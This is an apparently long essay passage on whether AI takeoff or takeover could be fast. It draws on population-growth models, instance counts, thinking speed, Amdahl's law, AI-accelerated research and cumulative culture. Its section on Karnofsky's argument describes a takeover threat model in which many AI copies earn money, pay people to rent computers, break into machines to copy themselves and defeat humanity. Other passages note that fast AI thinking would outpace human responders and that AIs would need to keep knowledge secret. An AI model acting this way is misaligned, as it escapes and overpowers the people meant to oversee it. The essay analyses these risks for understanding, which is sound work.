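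In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) questions whether the data can support any of these curves. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological data he considers better founded conflict slightly with the idea that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy. He agrees that growth sped up greatly around the industrial revolution, but thinks this may have been a single event rather than part of a much older trend. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates how much premodern growth came from innovation.

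The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would change the apparent trend. But he points out that discarding these figures also removes some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration. The data since 1500 are much better, and in his view they fit continuous acceleration well and a series of steady growth modes badly.

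There is good reason to think that growth sped up enormously as the population rose, but much less reason to trust any particular curve or the forecasts based on it. The reply to the slowness objection needs only the general link between population and growth. If progress was slow largely because there were few people to make it, then the number of years it took is a poor guide to how fast a population of minds that starts large or grows quickly would progress.

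### How quickly AI systems can multiply

Human populations grew slowly even when people used all their extra food to raise more children. At 2% a year, the fastest the world population has grown, doubling takes about 35 years. Each new person also needs about 20 years of care and teaching before they can do skilled work.

Training a new AI model can take months, but the developer has to do it only once and can then copy the trained model onto as many suitable computers as are available. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the danger of superintelligence, makes this argument. It argues that the hard part is getting a computer to do something at all, and that great speed and volume follow soon afterwards. A million instances would therefore be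 running soon after the creation of the first AI that could take over with that many.

The site estimates that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release. It compares this number to the population of a small nation, but gives the comparison little weight because an AI instance may never be much like a single person.

How many people's work those computers could do is a different question. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made a rough estimate for the research group Epoch AI. They first calculated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. (Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write.) They then needed to know how many tokens equal one person's working day, and tried two methods:

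- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On this measure OpenAI could deploy about 80 million workers.
- In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. On this measure the number is between 2.4 million and 24 million.

Combining the two gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Earlier researchers had divided the available computing power by a guess at the brain's computing power, which for OpenAI would give only about 100,000. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how to convert AI output into human work. They also cover only tasks GPT-5 could already do, so 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees.

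Seven million is small compared with the world's workforce, but it is about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people whom Epoch AI counts at the leading AI companies. If such a workforce could do AI research and its owner used it for that, it could speed up takeoff well before AI made up a large part of the economy. Most of Grace's objection about the Manhattan Project would also not apply to a developer with that many instances.

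In Kremer's model, each extra person is as likely as anyone else to have a new idea. This assumption is doubtful for copies of one AI model. Copies with identical weights may mostly try the same few approaches to a problem, whereas people may try many because they differ in temperament, upbringing and experience. Developers can give the copies different instructions or starting points, but a million copies will probably still produce fewer distinct ideas than a million equally able people.

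### What limits the number of instances

Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but each running instance needs chips, electricity and someone to pay for them.

An AI chip has to do the arithmetic for every token and move the model's weights and each instance's working record of its task in and out of memory. That record grows as the task goes on. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. In the simplest version of the calculation, the rack reaches its maximum total output with about 870 simultaneous users if each request is 8,000 tokens long, but with only 130 if each is 25,000 tokens long. Agents, which are instances that carry out long tasks with little supervision, usually need the longer records, so the same chips can run fewer of them.

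The same analysis estimates that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with this model. At 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed the analysis assumes users will accept, the chips could run between 14 million and 570 million instances at once. The low figure is for the long tasks that agents do. Demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold, so developers may soon have to choose which customers to serve, if they don't already.

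Electricity also limits how many AI systems can run. AI computing now uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now rates hardware by how many agents it can run per megawatt. The companies that own the data centres are also running short of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They can borrow more, but only while lenders expect AI to be profitable.

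Despite these limits, capacity is growing very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. The total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster mainly because newer chips handle long tasks much better.

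Total AI chip capacity will probably not keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that growth in new capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year. A Russian news report on the agent figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), explains that one change of chip generation raised the capacity of each chip about eightfold, whereas the next should raise it only about 2.2-fold. In a test with a real model, one of the leading chips achieved only about half its calculated capacity.

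Even the slower rate is far faster than human population growth. The human population took about 12,000 years to grow a thousandfold, from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 4 billion in the 1970s. A quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year takes about seven and a half years to grow that much, and one that grows 4.6-fold a year takes about four and a half.

Better software also lets more copies run on the same chips, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper computing, so we cannot just multiply it by the growth in chips. Developers also use much of the saving for larger models or longer reasoning instead of more copies. But the number of copies at any fixed level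 of ability can still grow faster than the supply of chips.

AI could also restore the feedback between output and population that weakened when richer people began having fewer children. A company that earns money from its AI instances can buy chips to run more instances, some of which can look for ways to run even more on the same chips. But chip supply would limit this growth, because chip factories take longer to build than AI systems take to copy.

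### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Most of the arguments above concern how more minds could speed up takeoff by making technology advance faster. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the number of AIs could also decide whether a takeover succeeds. He assumed AIs only about as capable as people, to show that the danger does not depend on superintelligence.

Karnofsky bases his argument on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. He supposes that the first AI able to do any intellectual job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. With as much computing as the training took, the developer could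 therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and grow into the billions. Karnofsky thinks they would have a good chance of defeating humanity if they wanted to and worked together.

The figure of 300 million depends on a training run far larger than any so far. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, and each copy needed as much computing power as in the original estimate, the computing power used for training could run only about 30,000 copies for a year. Some readers objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors would probably provide at least as much money again once the model had proved valuable, and that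 others could afford to train and run similar models as computing became cheaper.

People could still switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to be working throughout the economy by then, with many ways to earn money and to persuade or pay people to rent computers for them. Running only a few AIs might not be safe either, because the world would still be full of computers capable of running more, and one AI that broke into enough of them could start copying itself.

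Human history only partly supports the argument. A tiny population exterminated the moa in New Zealand, using technology inherited from many earlier generations. Numbers seem to have mattered most while that technology was being developed, and much less once people used it against animals that had no defence. AIs in conflict with humans would face opponents with modern technology, so numbers might matter more than they did in New Zealand. But Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on the AIs acting together, which a large population does not guarantee.

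### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics already offers an example of what many AI instances can do together. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

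If all the agents ran for the whole time, they worked for 880,000 hours, which would take one agent working day and night about a century. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if the agents began with someone else's method, they did about a century of work in less than four days. No university could recruit 10,000 expert mathematicians for four days.

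An agent-year is hard to compare with a year of a mathematician's work, because agents don't sleep, they write much faster than people, and with 10,000 of them on one problem, many probably repeated one another's work or followed dead ends. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to using many agents, because they can try different approaches at once and a computer can check the resulting proof without laboratory work. When each step depends on the result of the last, 10,000 agents may finish hardly sooner than one, and the only way to save much time is to speed up each step.

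## Speed of thought: what faster thinking shortens and what it does not

People have learned to think better through writing, arithmetic and good teaching, but they have never been able to speed up the individual steps of thinking by much. Throughout humanity's rise, every advance took at least as long as someone needed to think of it. An AI's thinking speed, by contrast, depends on the hardware, the size of the model and how much its owner will pay. An instance that thinks ten times as fast as a person can do ten years of human reasoning in one year, even if each step depends on the one before.

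### Measuring how fast an AI thinks

The usual measure of a model's thinking speed is how much text it produces per minute. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023) timed models as they counted up from one. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, produced about 370 words a minute, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo about 1,200. He took the human rate of thinking to be about 380 words a minute, so GPT-4 roughly matched a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo was about three times as fast. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a likely range of 0.5 to 20 times.

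The human rate of thought is uncertain. People speak at about 160 words a minute and read at about 300. The figure of 380 counts the words in the fragments people think in. Those fragments would come to about 4,200 words a minute if they were written out as full sentences.

Leading models are now much faster than GPT-4 was. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's best public model generated 103 tokens a second in November 2026. At Steinhardt's rate of four tokens for every three words, that is about 4,600 words a minute, or 12 times the human rate. He suspected two tokens per word was more realistic, which would make the model eight times as fast as a human. The model thinks at roughly the same speed as a person when measured against the figure of 4,200 words a minute for full sentences.

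Some smaller models are even faster. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest, at 939 tokens a second, which is about 110 times the human rate of 380 words a minute. However, it was not among the four models the firm rated most intelligent.

Tokens per second is also a poor guide to how soon a job will be finished, because a model that writes twice as fast but needs four times as many tokens takes twice as long. Claude Fable 5.2 reasons at length before it answers, so the first word of its answer takes almost four minutes to appear. Artificial Analysis found that it took 44 minutes per task on the firm's set of tests, while the median for comparable models was 13 minutes. It generated 275 million tokens on the full set, nearly four times the median.

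A model's speed can also change after its release. According to a comment on Steinhardt's forecast, one version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute when it was new and later at about 1,200.

### Why fast transistors do not make thought equally fast

Ngo points out that transistors can pass signals about four million times faster than neurons. If thought sped up by the same factor, an AI could do a day's worth of human thinking in about a fiftieth of a second. No AI thinks nearly that fast, because a thought takes far more than one signal.

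A language model produces a token by passing numbers through a long series of layers. Each layer needs the previous layer's result, and the model usually cannot start on the next token until it has finished the current one. The chips also have to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. In 2023, GPT-4 produced about eight tokens a second and a typical AI chip ran at about 1.4 billion cycles a second, so each token took about 170 million cycles. The brain's neurons are slow, but tens of billions of them work at once, and the connections that store what a person knows also carry the signals.

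Fetching a model's weights from memory can take longer than doing the arithmetic. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion weights, which take up 175 gigabytes at one byte each. The memory of an A100, a leading chip of the early 2020s, could deliver about 2,000 gigabytes a second. Because the model must read all its weights to produce each token, it can produce only about 12 tokens a second at that rate, however fast the transistors switch.

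Larger models are generally slower. In Steinhardt's tests of one family of models, a tenfold increase in size cut the speed to about a quarter. Developers have often used better hardware to run larger models instead of running the same model faster, which is one reason the most capable models have not sped up as much as the chips have.

None of this makes human speed a natural limit. *llms can be faster*, a piece on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that today's chatbots are a poor guide to how fast a human-level AI could be. It suggests a virtual-reality headset, which redraws a whole scene every hundredth of a second, as a better comparison. The headset shows that computers can do a great deal of work quickly, though drawing a scene is a different task from reasoning through a long argument. Signal speed would allow much faster AI, but we can't tell from it how much of that speed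 engineers can achieve.

### Exchanging copies for speed

A developer can make a model faster by dividing each calculation among more chips. Each chip then has fewer weights to fetch and less arithmetic to do, but the chips spend more of their time exchanging results. Steinhardt estimates that the computing power that runs k³ copies of a model can instead run one copy k² times as fast. Total output then falls to 1/k of what the k³ copies would produce together.

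With k = 5, the developer replaces 125 copies of a model with one that runs 25 times as fast. The fast copy does a fifth as much work per day as the 125 did together. But on a problem where each step depends on the last, the 125 copies might finish no sooner than one of them would alone, while the fast copy finishes in a twenty-fifth of the time. Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to run at five times human speed by default, so this exchange would bring a model to 5 × 25 = 125 times human speed.

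He thought the exchange would work for speed-ups of at least 100 times. In practice it stops working at smaller speed-ups. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* agrees that developers could keep quadrupling the speed for each doubling of the cost per token if chips could exchange messages without delay. But even the shortest message takes some time to arrive. Once the calculation is split into small enough pieces, these delays take up most of the time, and adding chips no longer helps much.

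Customers can already pay double the price for Anthropic's Fast mode, which generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Steinhardt's formula would give four times the speed for double the cost. Price is not the same as cost, so this comparison is only a rough check, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation. A 2.5-fold increase over the speed that Artificial Analysis measured would bring Claude Fable 5.2 to about 30 times the human rate of 380 words a minute.

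This speed would matter in a takeover as well as in takeoff. At 125 times human speed, an AI could do 250 days of thinking in a weekend. People who found something wrong on Monday would still have to work out a response at human speed, unless they had other AI systems they trusted to do it for them. The slowness objection assumes that a slow rise would give people time to respond, but how much time they have depends partly on how quickly the AI can think.

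### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a task that consists of thinking. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, now known as Amdahl's law. If a share s of a task's original time stays the same and the rest of the task runs f times as fast, the whole task runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/f) times as fast. However large f becomes, the whole task cannot run more than 1/s times as fast.

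Take a project that lasts 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for an experiment. If the thinking runs 100 times as fast, it takes 0.9 days instead of 90. The experiment still takes 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days, about a ninth of the original time. Making the thinking a million times as fast would save less than one more day. The same limit applies in other cases:

| Share of the task that is thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | If thinking is 100 times as fast | If thinking takes no time |
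|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The slow share can be physical work, such as growing a crop or building a factory, or it can be time spent waiting for a person. Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 could do several days' worth of human thinking before someone had to check on it. At 125 times human speed, three days of thinking takes about 35 minutes. If the person then needs an hour to check the result, each round takes 95 minutes, and even an infinitely fast AI could not shorten it to less than 60 minutes.

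Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, so it often underestimates how much time faster thinking saves. A faster thinker can change the task by planning more carefully and running fewer experiments, or by replacing some of them with calculations. People who get an answer in a minute instead of a week may also organise their work differently. But they have to find these changes, and some slow steps have no substitute.

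### Whether AI has sped up AI research

AI research is a good test of how much faster thinking helps, because most of it happens on computers and AI systems already do a lot of the programming. It also directly affects the speed of takeoff. If AI makes AI research faster, better models arrive sooner and may speed up the research again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. A Russian news article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration"), gives the figures behind these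 findings. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code. In September, agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves, up from 7.5% in April, and people contributed to the rest. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

Those figures help explain how AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. Suppose writing code takes a third of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would work 1.5 times as fast. If the researcher then had to spend half the saved time checking the code, the speedup would fall to 1.2 times.

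But Google's evidence is too weak to rule out a moderate speed-up. Part of the evidence is a survey of 12 senior staff, and another part is an index of Gemini's abilities based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with both a 30% speed-up and none. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. The index is much stronger evidence against a tenfold speed-up than against a small one.

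Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) ("Gemini now develops itself") adds that in parts of the research, models test hypotheses, train small test models and evaluate the results on their own. AI agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and the lab plans to increase their share, but producing a new version of Gemini is not yet fully automated.

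Both accounts may be right. AI's help could have grown between September and late November, and it could be a major factor in progress without yet making progress measurably faster. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* ("Gemini 4 has made an enormous leap in quality"), he did not explain how the lab uses recursive self-improvement, and he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. He has an interest in presenting the lab's methods as powerful. The October report is better evidence of how large the effect was up to September, and his interview suggests it may have grown since.

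Gains measured on single tasks are much larger. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one complicated code migration, in which engineers move software from one system to another, went six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports the figure but warns that such claims are almost impossible to check. A company is also likely to publicise its best example.

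Faster thinking seems to help most with work that AI can test for itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 other instances for eight days. They wrote a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop, starting from an empty folder. The instances wrote, tested and reviewed the code themselves, so they rarely had to wait for people. Much of the speed also came from the large number of instances.

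Faster thinking saves less time when people have to approve the results. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, three Google employees (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describe leaving Google's new model to look for ways to speed up a large program. It worked alone for 11 hours, and its changes cut the time needed to prepare a long session by about 40%. But human reviewers had to understand all six optimisations the paper describes before accepting two and rejecting four.

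Anthropic has reported that its Mythos model made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and proposes a stricter test: whether the AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Employees might well write code four times as fast and still fall far short of this. Redwood calls meeting the test a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic has achieved it.

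Even if a lab's staff really worked four times as fast, AI research would not speed up as much, because researchers often have to wait for experiments that use scarce computing power. If they spend half their time waiting, working four times as fast would raise their output by 60%, and working ten times as fast by about 80%. They could wait less by choosing smaller experiments or thinking harder about which ones to run. But an AI that does the thinking also needs chips, which the lab could otherwise use for experiments.

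Scientists in other fields report a similar pattern. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that amounts to working about 1.2 times as fast. They spent most of the saved time on more research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a greater need to check AI's output.

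OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, "High" for AI self-improvement under its own safety framework. *Testet e pavarura* ("Independent tests"), an Albanian news report, notes that this is the first model with that rating OpenAI has released outside the company. The rating describes what the model can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

The modest gains so far are a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do the rest of the work. Under Amdahl's law, automating half of a job can make it at most twice as fast, automating 90% at most ten times, and automating 99% at most 100 times. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few steps, so a lab could see little improvement for years and then a great deal in a short time. In a survey for a report that the research firm Gladstone AI published in October 2026, specialists at Anthropic,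 OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months. If they are right, people would no longer be the slowest part of AI research, but the labs would still have to wait for chips and training runs.

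## Learning from others: human culture and parallel learning between AI copies

For most of the 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared, people had brains about the size of ours but no farming, writing or metal. They lacked these because they had fewer earlier discoveries to build on, not because they thought more slowly than people do today. The stock of discoveries grew through *cumulative culture*, in which people pass on knowledge and skills and improve them over generations, until nobody could invent the result alone.

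The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that making a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Four of the tools had no other use. Small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affect how the arrow flies. A gifted person who had never seen an arrow would be very unlikely to work all this out in one lifetime, but could learn it from a good arrow-maker.

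Even simple ideas can be hard to find. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on what human culture implies for AI, gives the example of numbers. Small children learn to count to a hundred, but hardly anyone would invent counting if they grew up without it. Europeans used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, even though they are clumsy for arithmetic and have no zero. They learned a better system from Latin translations of Arabic books. The Romans were no less intelligent than the people who now learn that system at school.

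The essay overstates its case when it argues that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees and are only better at imitating. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people build virtual totem poles by combining six basic materials into more and more complex parts, and compared them with simple computer players. Human reasoning was important for finding new combinations, but groups still produced more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

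### How accurately people copy

A skill lasts only as long as people keep learning it. Suppose one master teaches one apprentice in each generation, and each apprentice has a probability p of learning the skill well enough to teach it. The expected number of apprenticeships, up to and including the first failure, is 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 90% to 95% halves the failure rate, which doubles the expected number from 10 to 20. If a generation lasts 25 years, the skill survives for about 500 years on average instead of 250. With p at 99%, it would survive for about 2,500 years.

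Adding apprentices helps even more. If each master teaches three people, and each independently has a 90% chance of learning the skill, all three fail only once in a thousand generations. A large community can therefore keep a difficult skill that a small one would probably lose, even if its members learn no better.

Computer simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggest that culture can build up only if animals copy one another accurately enough. When the simulated animals already learned mostly from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When they began by learning mostly alone, which is more realistic, copying had to be close to 100% accurate. The model's assumptions put social learning at a disadvantage, so it may overestimate how accurate copying needs to be.

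People have found many ways to copy each other more accurately. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists language, breaking a skill into simpler steps, and deliberate teaching. Hunter-gatherers often teach by letting children watch, sometimes slowing down their own movements. Compulsory schooling came only with the Industrial Revolution.

Derex and Brand's *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales* describes an experiment by Morgan and colleagues (2015) that measured how much teaching helps people learn to make stone tools. Adults learned to strike sharp flakes from a stone, each learning from the previous person in a chain. Some learners saw only the finished flakes, some watched, and others received help through gestures or speech. Each lesson lasted five minutes, and the researchers then assessed more than 6,000 pieces of flint. People who had a teacher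 made more tools, worked faster and wasted less stone than those who only watched, and spoken teaching worked best. For most of human history, though, a teacher could reach only the people within earshot.

### Henrich's model and the Tasmanian toolkit

Henrich's paper contains a mathematical model of how a population gains or loses a skill. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most fall short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Learners also make different mistakes, and a few end up better than the person they copied. The spread of their results is β. If N people learn from one another, the average skill changes in each generation by

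−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Errors push skill down, and having more learners pushes it up, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the best. If β is 1, the change per generation is:

| Skill | 800 learners | 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (α = 6) | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| Harder (α = 8) | −0.7 | +0.9 |

A population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800 would keep improving at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. These values of α and β are only illustrative, and Henrich hoped that archaeologists would eventually measure real ones. Extra learners bring diminishing returns because the formula uses a logarithm. Going from a thousand learners to a million adds only as much as going from one to a thousand.

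Henrich built the model to explain why people in Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer compared, lost tools and skills after the sea cut them off from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland, 200 km away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one site, bone tools fell from one for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago to one for every 15 about 3,000 years later, and then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived on the island, of whom perhaps 800 were potential learners of any one craft. He rejects the idea that the climate made the missing tools useless, because people in Tierra del Fuego lived in similar or harsher conditions and used nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.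 The Fuegians were also more numerous and stayed in contact with groups further north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute both the history and the model. They argue that bone points are the only objects Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easily made by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making harder things, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. They also had a rich body of songs, dances and stories. If a shrinking number of learners caused the hardest skills to be lost first, Tasmanians should have lost these skills before they lost bone points.

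The model also depends on whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues found that population size has no effect on skill if everyone learns only from a parent, and they cite studies of small societies in which parents do most of the teaching. Of the eight studies they looked at that compared population size with other possible causes of complex technology, such as a risky food supply, only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

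Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that children often learn from their parents first and then copy someone better. In the original model, even a little of this later copying is enough for population size to matter, although skills then change more slowly. They also argue that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. A village of 200 that trades and marries with its neighbours shares the knowledge of thousands, so the village's size is a poor measure of how many people its members can learn from.

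This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how many people shared information in most prehistoric societies. Tasmania is weak evidence on its own, but the case for cumulative culture does not depend on it, since nobody disputes that people inherit most of their technology. It is still uncertain how much faster culture grows when more people take part, and the same uncertainty applies to large numbers of AI instances.

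### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can test the effect of group size without estimates of prehistoric populations. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, describe an experiment that Derex and three colleagues published in 2013. Participants in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, then tried to make and improve them over many rounds. Larger groups were more likely to improve the tools, less likely to make them worse, and more likely to keep both kinds.

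However, in *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had successive groups build paper planes, and the planes improved most in the smaller populations. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research groups, that found a benefit from larger groups. They acknowledge that many of these let participants combine ideas from several people, whereas in Henrich's model everyone copies one person.

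Too much contact can also slow innovation. In another experiment that Derex and Mesoudi discuss, people could refine a technology or combine technologies that had developed separately. Members of fully connected groups soon settled on similar solutions and had less left to combine, so they innovated more slowly than members of partly connected groups. Models give the same result, because too much contact leaves everyone with the same ideas. In these models, groups also lose skills if they have too little contact.

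AI instances that share weights are at the extreme end of this range. In Henrich's terms, copying a model exactly makes both α and β zero, so copying loses nothing but also produces no lucky mistakes. Any improvement has to come from what the instances learn in their work. A developer who wants many different ideas may have to keep some groups of instances apart.

### What AI inherits from people

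Grace's point that human power comes from shared knowledge also applies within modern societies. People with exceptional intelligence live much as everyone else does. Someone twice as intelligent as anyone else would not have technology twice as good, and could just buy more of the technology that everyone shares. So a clever AI would not automatically become powerful. Grace also sees no reason why an AI somewhat more capable than people would build up a private stock of knowledge, any more than a household does. If the AI's owner sells its work, its discoveries add to what humans know.

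Ngo had already replied to this in the 2020 essay, arguing that AIs could learn from one another too. If a large population of AIs passed on what each had learned, it could have a cumulative culture of its own.

AI systems would not have to begin where humans began, because developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. A model therefore starts with arithmetic, calculus, chemistry and the history of earlier mistakes. People took thousands of years to invent zero and centuries more to adopt it everywhere, but a model learns to use it during a training run that lasts months. The objection that an AI takeover would be slow because the human rise was slow assumes that AI would have to go through a similar process, which is plainly wrong for written knowledge.

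But Grace points out that people learn from more than writing. They also learn from habits and customs, from working beside others, and from objects. Someone who buys a factory benefits from all the thought that went into it, even if no document explains the placement of the machines. An AI could learn some of this by working in the factory, but only if people let it.

Inherited knowledge also gives AI no lead over the people who wrote it down. The moa could not share or copy the culture of the humans who reached New Zealand, but people have the same textbooks that an AI has read, and can ask other AI systems to explain them. To get far ahead, AIs would have to learn new things faster than people do and keep at least some of what they learn secret.

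### How parallel learning works

A person who has learned something cannot copy the change in their brain into someone else's. They have to describe it or demonstrate it, and the other person has to practise. AI instances with the same weights can share the change itself. Steinhardt credits this argument to Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks. The procedure has five steps:

1. A developer runs many instances of one model, all with identical weights.
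2. Each instance does different work, and the developer records how well it went, such as whether a program ran or a customer accepted an answer.
3. For each record, a training program calculates a small change to every weight that would have made a good result more likely. This list of changes is a *gradient*.
4. A central computer averages the gradients and changes the weights accordingly.
5. Every instance receives the new weights and starts the next round with something from all the others' experience.

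An instance can therefore get better at a problem it has never encountered because another instance has encountered it. Steinhardt calculated that a million instances of a chatbot, each talking to people for one hour, would together observe 114 years of conversation. He thought that a leading developer in 2030 could have about a million copies learning at human speed. He reached this figure in two ways. The computers that train such a model could run about 1.5 million copies, and a chatbot with 250 million daily users would produce about a million days' worth of text each day. In one day, a million copies would gain about 2,500 years of experience between them.

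### Why a million days are not 2,500 years

The first limit on parallel learning is statistical. One conversation is a poor guide to how a model should change, because much of what happens in it is due to chance. Averaging many conversations removes most of this noise and leaves the useful part, but once the average is accurate, more conversations hardly change it.

This begins to happen at the *critical batch size*, where a batch is the set of examples used in one update. Sam McCandlish and colleagues, who developed the idea in 2018, found that the progress from one update is roughly the largest possible progress divided by (1 + C/B), where B is the number of examples and C is the critical batch size. If C is a million, a batch of 10,000 examples gives about 1% of the largest possible progress, a million gives 50%, and 100 million gives 99%. Doubling the batch therefore nearly doubles the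 progress when the batch is far below the critical size, but once it reaches that size, even a hundredfold increase only about doubles the progress.

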